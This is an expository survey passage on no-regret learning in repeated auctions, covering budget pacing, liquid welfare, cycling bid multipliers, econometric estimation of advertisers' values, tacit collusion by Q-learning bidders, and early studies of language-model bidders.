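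The buyer's actual gain from bidding 0 in that round would be only 0.06, because some of the purchases are profitable. Ordinary regret can therefore be small while the seller earns far too much. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which the buyer has negative regret but the seller earns more than Myerson revenue, and the excess grows in proportion to T. For a single buyer in first-price auctions, the paper shows that keeping the estimated gain from always bidding 0 small is enough to limit this excess. It uses this result to design a no-regret program that limits the seller's total excess revenue to a constant, however many rounds there are.

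Zhao's method requires bidders to know the distribution of their own values. Cai and colleagues remove this requirement for a single buyer by estimating the distribution from the values seen so far. The estimate is biased low so that its Myerson revenue is very unlikely to exceed that of the true distribution. Using this estimate adds a term of order √(T ln T) to the bounds on both the buyer's regret and the seller's excess revenue.

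## What changes when bidders have budgets or return targets?

Advertisers often give their bidding programs spending limits as well as a goal. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical instruction, which is to get as many clicks as possible while spending at most $1,000 a day and at most $2 per click on average. These limits link thousands of auctions, so a bid that is best in each auction on its own can be a mistake over the whole day.

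### Why truthful bidding stops being optimal

*Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a bidder with a budget earns more by bidding below their value. The bidder values each item at $5 and has $10 to spend in a series of second-price auctions. If they bid $5 every time, they win the first six items and run out of money, for a profit of $30 − $10 = $20. If they bid $2, they skip some expensive items early on and win seven for the same $10, for a profit of $25.

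When money is scarce, a bidder should buy the items with the most value per dollar, which it can do by bidding a fixed fraction of each item's value. This is called pacing, and the fraction is the pacing multiplier. For example, a bidder with a multiplier of one half wins exactly those items that cost less than half of what they are worth to it. Conitzer and colleagues prove that some multiplier is always a best response to the rivals' bids if bidders can choose how much of a tied item to take.

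A required return has the opposite effect, because it can make it worthwhile to pay more for some items than the target would allow for those items alone. In an example from Lucier and colleagues, each item has a value of 1, the bidder wants as much value as possible, and total value must be at least twice total payments. The highest rival bid, which sets the price, is 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability. A bidder who bids 0.5 meets the target on every item won, but wins only the items priced at 0.25. Bidding 1 wins every item at an average price of 0.5, which doubles the value won and still just meets the target, because the items bought at 0.25 offset those bought at 0.75.

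### Adjusting the multiplier

A bidder cannot know the right multiplier in advance. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, study a simple rule for learning it, which Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur introduced. The bidder bids v/(1 + μ), where μ is a shading level that starts at zero. With a budget of B for T rounds, the target spending per round is ρ = B/T. After paying z in a round, the bidder updates μ to

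μ + ε(z − ρ),

or to zero if this is negative. Here ε is the step size, and there is also an upper limit on μ. The table shows a run for a bidder with value 1, a target of 0.2 per round and a step size of 1.

| Round | μ | Bid | Rival's bid | Payment | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
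| 5 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |

After five rounds, the bidder has spent 1.1 instead of the planned 1.0, and μ equals the difference, 0.1. In general, until μ reaches zero or its upper limit, it equals the step size times the overspending so far. In practice the step size is much smaller, typically proportional to 1/√T.

Lucier and colleagues add a second shading level for the return target. This level rises after rounds that return less than required and falls after rounds that return more. The bidder uses whichever level gives the lower bid, but updates both. If the updates are small enough, the bidder never exceeds the budget or misses the return target, whatever the rivals do.

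### Liquid welfare

Ordinary welfare is hard to achieve when budgets are tight, because a bidder may value many items highly but be unable to pay for them. Economists therefore use liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's total value Vᵢ only up to their budget Bᵢ:

LW = Σᵢ min(Bᵢ, Vᵢ).

For a bidder with a return target, Vᵢ is first divided by the required return. Liquid welfare is the most an all-knowing seller could charge for the allocation.

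In second-price auctions, vanishing regret does not guarantee any fixed share of the optimal liquid welfare, even if nobody overbids. *Liquid Welfare Guarantees for No-Regret Learning in Sequential Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2022) gives a simple version of a counterexample by Gaitonde and colleagues. Two bidders value every item at 1, but one has a budget of 0.01 per round and the other a budget of 1. The poorer bidder always bids 1 and the richer one always bids 0. As in the earlier example with overbidding, neither has any regret, but liquid welfare is 1% of the optimum.

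The pacing rule would not produce these bids. The richer bidder spends nothing, so their μ stays at zero and they keep bidding their full value of 1. The poorer bidder then has to pay 1 for each item and soon lowers their bids.

### Why pacing achieves half the optimum

Gaitonde and colleagues prove that if all bidders use this rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the optimum, minus a term that becomes negligible over time. The result holds even if the multipliers never settle, and it covers first-price and second-price auctions, among others. Values must be independent from round to round, but different bidders' values may be correlated within a round. For n bidders with values up to 1 over T rounds, the subtracted term is of order n√(T ln(nT)). Ignoring constants, this is about 40,000 for ten bidders and a million rounds, or 4% of the number of rounds.

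The proof compares what each bidder wins with what they would win in the best allocation. A bidder whose total value reaches their budget already contributes as much as possible. For any other bidder, there are two kinds of rounds:

- When μ is zero, the bidder bids their full value. If they lose, the winner pays at least that much, so the value they miss is no more than the seller's revenue from the round.
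- When μ is above zero, it has risen from zero and usually returns there later, so overspending and underspending cancel out. The bidder therefore spends about ρ per round. They never bid above their value, so they also win at least ρ in value per round, which is the most that the best allocation can contribute on average.

The total shortfall from the optimum is therefore at most about the seller's revenue. Revenue is at most liquid welfare, because nobody pays more than their budget or the value they win. If W is liquid welfare and OPT is its optimum, then W ≥ OPT − W, so W ≥ OPT/2. This resembles the smoothness argument for second-price auctions without overbidding, but it relies on how the pacing rule works rather than on low regret.

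Lucier and colleagues extend the guarantee of one half to bidders with both budgets and return targets. If the required return is γ and a bidder with value v loses after bidding at least v/γ, the winner's payment covers the loss in liquid welfare. The return target never lowers the bid below v/γ, so any lower bid must be due to the budget, and the earlier argument about average spending applies.

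### First-price auctions

In first-price auctions, low regret is enough to guarantee a fixed share of the optimal liquid welfare. Fikioris and Tardos show that this share is at least about 41% if every bidder does nearly as well as they would with the best fixed multiplier. The guarantee holds for any pattern of values, even if bidders use different learning rules. The counterexample for second-price auctions fails here because the poorer bidder would have to pay their own bid of 1.

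No such guarantee can exceed 50%. Suppose two bidders each have a budget of 100 for 10,000 rounds, and the first values each item at 1 while the second values each at 0.01. If the first bidder wins every item at a price of 0.01, they use up their budget and liquid welfare is 100. The best allocation gives the first bidder 100 items and the second the other 9,900, which raises liquid welfare to 199. But the second bidder has no regret, because they cannot profit at a price of 0.01, and the first has almost none if the second bids just below that price.

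When budgets are limited, no bidding rule can guarantee vanishing regret against arbitrary rivals, because a bidder doesn't know whether to spend now or save for cheaper items later. For values of at most 1, Fikioris and Tardos give a rule that earns at least a fraction B/T (the budget per round) of the best fixed multiplier's profit, apart from a term that becomes negligible over many rounds. If every bidder's budget is 0.5 per round, this fraction is one half, and their formula's guarantee for liquid welfare falls to about 35%.

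The best fixed multiplier is also a weaker benchmark here because, as *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) notes, the best strategy in a first-price auction is no longer to multiply every value by the same number. If the highest rival bid is always 1, for example, a bidder should bid just above 1 whether their value is 2 or 3.

### Multipliers that cycle

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) studies how multipliers move in second-price auctions with return targets. Each bidder raises their multiplier when doing better than the target and lowers it when doing worse. With two bidders, many small items and continuous adjustment, the multipliers settle if they stay bounded, but with three bidders they can cycle forever.

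The example has three bidders and three types of item, and two bidders want each type. One of the two values it about twice as much as the other and usually wins, but the other's bid sets the price. If bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2 has to pay more and lowers their bids. Bidder 3 then pays less and bids more, which raises the price for bidder 1, who lowers their bids. The same steps repeat with increases and decreases swapped. In simulations, bids also cycle in a ring of five bidders, but a ring of four settles, with multipliers alternating between high and low from one bidder to the next.

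The movements can also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in starting bids lead to completely different outcomes. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs markets in which the multipliers move as much like Chua's circuit, a well-known chaotic electronic circuit, as desired. Chaos can occur with just two bidders and two items if bidders adjust in discrete rounds with large enough steps.

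First-price auctions are more stable. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that the same adjustment rule always converges when bidders have return targets and there are many small items. Each bidder ends up bidding the most they could pay for an item and still meet their target on that item alone.

### Fluctuating multipliers imply regret

Yang, Kumar and Kroer show in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (October 2026) that cycling usually makes bidders do worse on average.

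Suppose a bidder values every item at 1, the highest rival bid is uniform between 0 and 1, and the budget is 0.125 per round. A constant multiplier of 0.5 wins half the rounds at an average price of 0.25, which uses exactly the budget and earns a profit of 0.375 per round. Alternating between multipliers of 0.1 and 0.7 costs the same but wins only 40% of the rounds, for a profit of 0.275, because the bidder sometimes pays 0.6 for an item and at other times misses one that costs 0.2. Total regret therefore grows by 0.1 per round, which is linear in the number of rounds.

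Yang and colleagues prove a general version for second-price auctions. If μₜ is the shading level in round t and μ̄ is its average, regret is at least

(σ/2)·Σₜ(μₜ − μ̄)² + μ*·(B − total spending) − v̄.

Here μ* is the best fixed shading level in hindsight, v̄ is the highest possible value, and σ is larger when the bidder's maximum profit changes more smoothly with spending. The first term is the loss from fluctuation, and the second is the loss from leaving money unspent when the budget is tight. A similar bound holds for return targets.

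The smoothness condition is necessary. If the highest rival bid were always 0.5, a bidder whose multiplier moved between 0.6 and 0.8 would win every round at the same price and have no regret.

### No efficient procedure works for everyone

Without budgets or return targets, each bidder can guarantee vanishing regret whatever the others do, so all of them can achieve it at once. With these limits, no bidder has such a guarantee against arbitrary rivals. Yang and colleagues show that, in general, bidders can't ensure that they do well against each other even by all using the same well-designed rule, which answers a question Gaitonde and colleagues left open.

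Their theorem concerns n bidders in T second-price auctions, where T grows at least in proportion to n but no faster than some fixed power of it. Bidders choose multipliers before seeing their values, which come from the same distribution every round. Unless there are efficient randomised algorithms for PPAD-hard problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, no efficient procedure can guarantee every bidder both expected regret and expected overspending of order

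n^(−c)·T

for any fixed c > 0. The same holds for return targets, with the shortfall from the target in place of overspending.

The theorem rules out even very weak guarantees. With c = 0.1, for example, it rules out a bound on regret per round that halves only when the number of bidders grows about a thousandfold. It also rules out guarantees of order √T, which are standard for a single learner. The theorem still applies if the advertising platform chooses everyone's multipliers together. It does not cover markets in which the number of rounds is exponential in n, since bidders would then have time to find an equilibrium by brute force and keep to it.

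The proof shows that a successful procedure would solve a PPAD-hard problem: finding an approximate pacing equilibrium, in which each bidder either spends their whole budget or bids their full value. If every bidder had little regret and stayed within budget, the previous bound would force all the multipliers to be nearly constant, and bidders with money left over would hardly be shading their bids. The multipliers would then form such an equilibrium. To make the bound apply, Yang and colleagues add a small share of rounds in which two randomly chosen bidders have independent, uniformly distributed values. These rounds make profits smooth enough without making the problem easy.

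Without budgets or return targets, low regret does not force bids to settle, so this obstacle does not arise.

Yang and colleagues also simulate the three-bidder market of Paes Leme and colleagues, with budgets in some runs and return targets in others. They try several common ways of adjusting the multipliers, including the rule above. The multipliers cycle in every case, and each bidder's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the step size is proportional to 1/√T.

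### High welfare with unhappy bidders

The guarantee of half the optimal liquid welfare is compatible with the impossibility result because the guarantee concerns liquid welfare and the impossibility result concerns individual bidders' regret. The bidder who alternates between multipliers of 0.1 and 0.7 loses more than a quarter of their possible profit. But they win 0.4 in value per round, which exceeds their budget of 0.125, so their contribution to liquid welfare is at its maximum. Conversely, in the example with a richer and a poorer bidder, nobody has any regret, but liquid welfare is only 1% of the optimum.

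The impossibility result also concerns the hardest markets, and typical ones may be easier. Gaitonde and colleagues simulated the pacing rule on auction data from Microsoft's Bing, with all the larger campaigns learning at once. In second-price auctions, regret over T auctions grew roughly as T^0.58, so running a hundred times as many auctions reduced regret per auction by a factor of about seven. In simulations by Lucier and colleagues, regret per round also appeared to vanish, including in some where the multipliers had not settled.

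## Do real bidders behave like no-regret learners?

Whether real bidders have low regret is hard to test because regret depends on what an item is worth to the bidder, which outsiders rarely know. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, avoid this problem by calculating how much regret an advertiser's bids would imply for each value the advertiser might have.

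### Inferring values from regret

An advertising platform has a record of all the bids, so it can calculate how many clicks an advertiser would have received from any fixed bid, and at what cost. Let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks from always bidding b instead of the actual bids, and ΔC(b) the extra cost. A value per click v and a regret of ε are consistent with the data if

v·ΔP(b) − ΔC(b) ≤ ε for every bid b.

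Suppose an advertiser received 10 clicks for $5. A higher fixed bid would have brought 12 clicks for $7, and a lower one 8 clicks for $3.40. If the advertiser has no regret, two more clicks were not worth another $2, so a click is worth at most $1. Two fewer clicks would have saved $1.60, so a click is worth at least $0.80.

Sometimes no value gives zero regret. If the lower bid had cost only $2.60, it would have saved $2.40, and a click would have to be worth at least $1.20 to justify the actual bids, which contradicts the upper limit of $1. The smallest possible regret is then $0.20, at a value of $1.10. At that value, the advertiser made a profit of $6, while either fixed bid would have made $6.20, so the relative regret is about 3%.

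The method assumes that the advertiser's value stays constant, but not that bids are in equilibrium or that the analyst knows the learning rule.

### Advertisers on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They chose nine advertising accounts that were in the same industry and changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, so the accounts probably used bidding software. Each account had many listings, and each listing paired an ad with a search term and had its own bid. Bing used a generalised second-price auction, in which higher bidders get better slots and pay, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept their slot. This auction is not truthful when there are several slots.

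In a typical account, about 30% of listings had a smallest possible regret of practically zero or less. For the other 70%, relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Bids averaged about 60% of the inferred values.

Aggarwal and colleagues cite this study as showing that advertisers' behaviour is consistent with no-regret learning, but the evidence is mixed. The method picks the value that gives each advertiser the lowest regret, so true regret may be higher, even for the 30%. But a week is a short time to learn. With payoffs between 0 and 1, 100 possible bids and one update an hour, the earlier guarantee for multiplicative weights still allows an average regret of 0.33 after a week. Some of the apparent regret could also come from values that changed during the week.

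### A laboratory test with known values

The Bing data cannot show whether the inferred values are correct. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, tested the method on data from an experiment in which they assigned the values. They divided 120 people into groups of five, and each group competed for five advertising slots in 1,500 auctions, one per second. Each participant received a random value between 21 and 45 coins per click and could change their bid at any time. Half the groups used the truthful VCG auction and half the generalised second-price auction. Some participants were told their value, while others had to work it out from their profits.

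Regret fell as people gained experience. In the second half of the session, participants earned 10–20% less than their best fixed bids would have earned, depending on the version of the experiment. But the average hides a large difference between participants:

- those with the highest value lost less than 6%
- those with the lowest value lost more than 50%.

Participants with low values bid too much. Nisan and Noti suggest that they were frustrated at repeatedly getting the worst slots and so kept trying to win better ones. Values were assigned at random, so differences in education or ability cannot explain the pattern. The percentage makes their loss in coins look larger than it was, because they had little to gain.

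The opposite happens in the second-price simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan, where the losing program bids too little and the seller loses revenue. In the experiment, revenue matched or exceeded the theoretical prediction. Welfare was also high, at about 90–95% of the maximum, although people never settled on fixed bids. They changed them more and more often, even in the VCG auction when they knew their values.

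The table compares values inferred from regret with values inferred by assuming some form of equilibrium or best response. Errors are root-mean-square, as a percentage of the true value.

| Auction | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | Value with the lowest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Generalised second-price | Value with the lowest regret | 25.5% |
| Generalised second-price | Best response to rivals' bids | 28.9% |
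| Generalised second-price | Equilibrium with VCG prices | 30.6% |

The regret method does at least as well as the others, although only its advantage over the last method is statistically significant. All the methods do badly for people with low values. In the VCG auction, the regret method's error is about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. The method tends to overestimate low values because people with low values bid as if their values were higher.

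*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2017) improves the estimates by averaging over all possible values, giving more weight to those that imply less regret. This was more accurate than the lowest-regret method and methods based on Nash equilibrium, in this experiment and in a separate set of two-player games.

### Predicting advertisers' bids

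If advertisers learn from their payoffs, a model of learning should help predict their next bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested this on several thousand Bing advertisers, with two weeks of data on 13 popular search terms. They first estimated each advertiser's value with the improved method. Their main model assumes each advertiser moves their bid every hour in the direction that would have raised the previous hour's profit. This is gradient ascent on the bid itself, rather than on the probabilities of different bids as in earlier sections. The step size comes from the advertiser's past bids.

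In the first test, the models learned from the first 90% of each advertiser's active hours and predicted the rest. In the second, they learned from nighttime bids and predicted daytime bids, for 260 advertisers whose daytime bids were clearly higher. The table shows average errors as a percentage of the actual bid. The two columns are not directly comparable because the forecasts differ in length.

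| Model | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a standard machine-learning method) using recent bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best response to the previous hour, with a penalty for large changes | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Best fixed bid so far | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

Gradient ascent predicts much better than a pure best response when conditions are similar, and better than the random forest when they change. But this is weaker evidence for no-regret learning than it may seem. Adding a penalty for large changes to the best-response model cuts its error from 27.4% to 11.8%, so a large part of the improvement comes from assuming that advertisers change their bids slowly. In the night-to-day test, gradient ascent also had up-to-date information on clicks and prices, which the random forest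 lacked. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave such information to a neural network, its error was only slightly higher than gradient ascent's.

They also found that many advertisers seem to want a particular level of visibility as well as profitable clicks. Adding this goal to the model reduced the median error from 9.3% to 7.8% and improved predictions for 68% of advertisers. An advertiser who pays extra to be seen can appear to have high regret when the analyst counts only the profit from clicks.

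### Q-learning programs

Some bidding programs learn in ways that do not guarantee low regret. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulate Q-learning, a common method in which a program keeps an estimate Q(b) of the long-run payoff from each bid b. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After earning r from a bid, it updates the estimate for that bid to

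(1 − α)·Q(b) + α·(r + γ·max Q),

where max Q is its highest current estimate. The learning rate α is 0.05, and the weight γ on future payoffs is 0.99. The estimates for all other bids stay the same.

Banchio and Skrzypacz had two such programs compete in a million auctions, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each program had a value of 1 for the item and could choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. In second-price auctions, the programs settled on 0.95, the highest bid allowed. In first-price auctions, average revenue was only 0.24.

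The programs do not keep track of each other's past bids, so they cannot retaliate when a rival bids higher. Low prices persist because of outdated estimates. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction, and each earns 0.35 per round on average. One then switches to 0.35 and wins every round. The other starts losing, tries different bids and eventually settles on 0.35 too. Each now earns only 0.325. The first program still has a high estimate for 0.30 from when both bid that amount, so it tries 0.30 again. If both happen to try lower bids at about the same time, those bids earn more, and both programs return to them.

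When the programs instead update the estimates for all bids after each round, this collusion disappears. While the rival bids 0.35, a bid of 0.30 would earn nothing, so its estimate falls quickly and neither program has a reason to return to it. Bids then rise to about 0.90. Updating all the estimates requires the seller to announce the lowest bid that would have won, as Google has done since it moved its display advertising auctions to a first-price format in 2019. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could help more sophisticated programs collude.

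Second-price auctions avoid the problem because a program that outbids its rival has no reason to lower its bid again. In a first-price auction, the program saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, so the two are more likely to end up at the same low price again. Further simulations support this explanation. Programs that start with a bias towards bidding 0.40 return to competitive bids in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction. Programs given an artificial tendency to try lower bids often end up with low prices in both. Prices also stay competitive in auctions where the winner pays mostly the second-highest bid and a little of their own, so the difference does not depend on the existence of a dominant strategy.

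EXP3, described earlier, also learns only from the bid it played but still guarantees vanishing regret, so this limited feedback does not by itself cause high regret. Hartline attributes the collusion to a statistical mistake in Q-learning, which treats the payoff from each bid as a draw from an unchanging distribution even though the rival is also learning.

Two programs that keep bidding 0.25 in a first-price auction have very high regret. Each earns 0.375 per round, while always bidding 0.30 would earn 0.70. Two no-regret bidders could not stay at such a price. The comparison between auction formats can therefore reverse:

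| Bidders | Values | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, updating only the bid played | 1 and 1 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Multiplicative weights | 1 and 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.27 |

The difference in the bidders' values also matters, because two Q-learners with equal values can each win some rounds, whereas the low-value bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation soon loses every round and stops learning.

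An analyst who sees only the bids could easily mistake this collusion for competition. If both programs always bid 0.25, the method of Nekipelov and colleagues finds zero regret for any value between 0.25 and 0.35, although the true value is 1. Hartline reports a similar problem with audits for collusion between sellers. If the auditor does not know the sellers' costs, high prices set by Q-learning programs can look like competition between sellers with higher costs.

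### Language models

There is little direct evidence on the regret of language models in repeated auctions. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measures it in other repeated decisions and games. When the models could see what every option would have earned, their total regret often grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for a no-regret learner. This held for many patterns of changing payoffs, but not all.

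Most auction experiments were not designed to test for no-regret learning. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compares language models with people across auction formats, but its main experiments use single auctions, so bidders cannot learn from earlier rounds. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also uses separate auctions. It studies how the presentation of the rules affects language models, for example by comparing a sealed second-price auction with one in which the price rises until only one bidder remains.

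The closest evidence on repeated bidding comes from *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), which simulates households that buy and sell electricity in repeated auctions. Language models completed more trades in the early rounds than an ε-greedy learning rule because they did not need to try random prices first. But when all the participants were language models, sellers gradually pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, and prices had not settled by the end of the simulation. We can't tell from these prices whether the models had high regret, since no-regret learners can also stay away from a Nash equilibrium.
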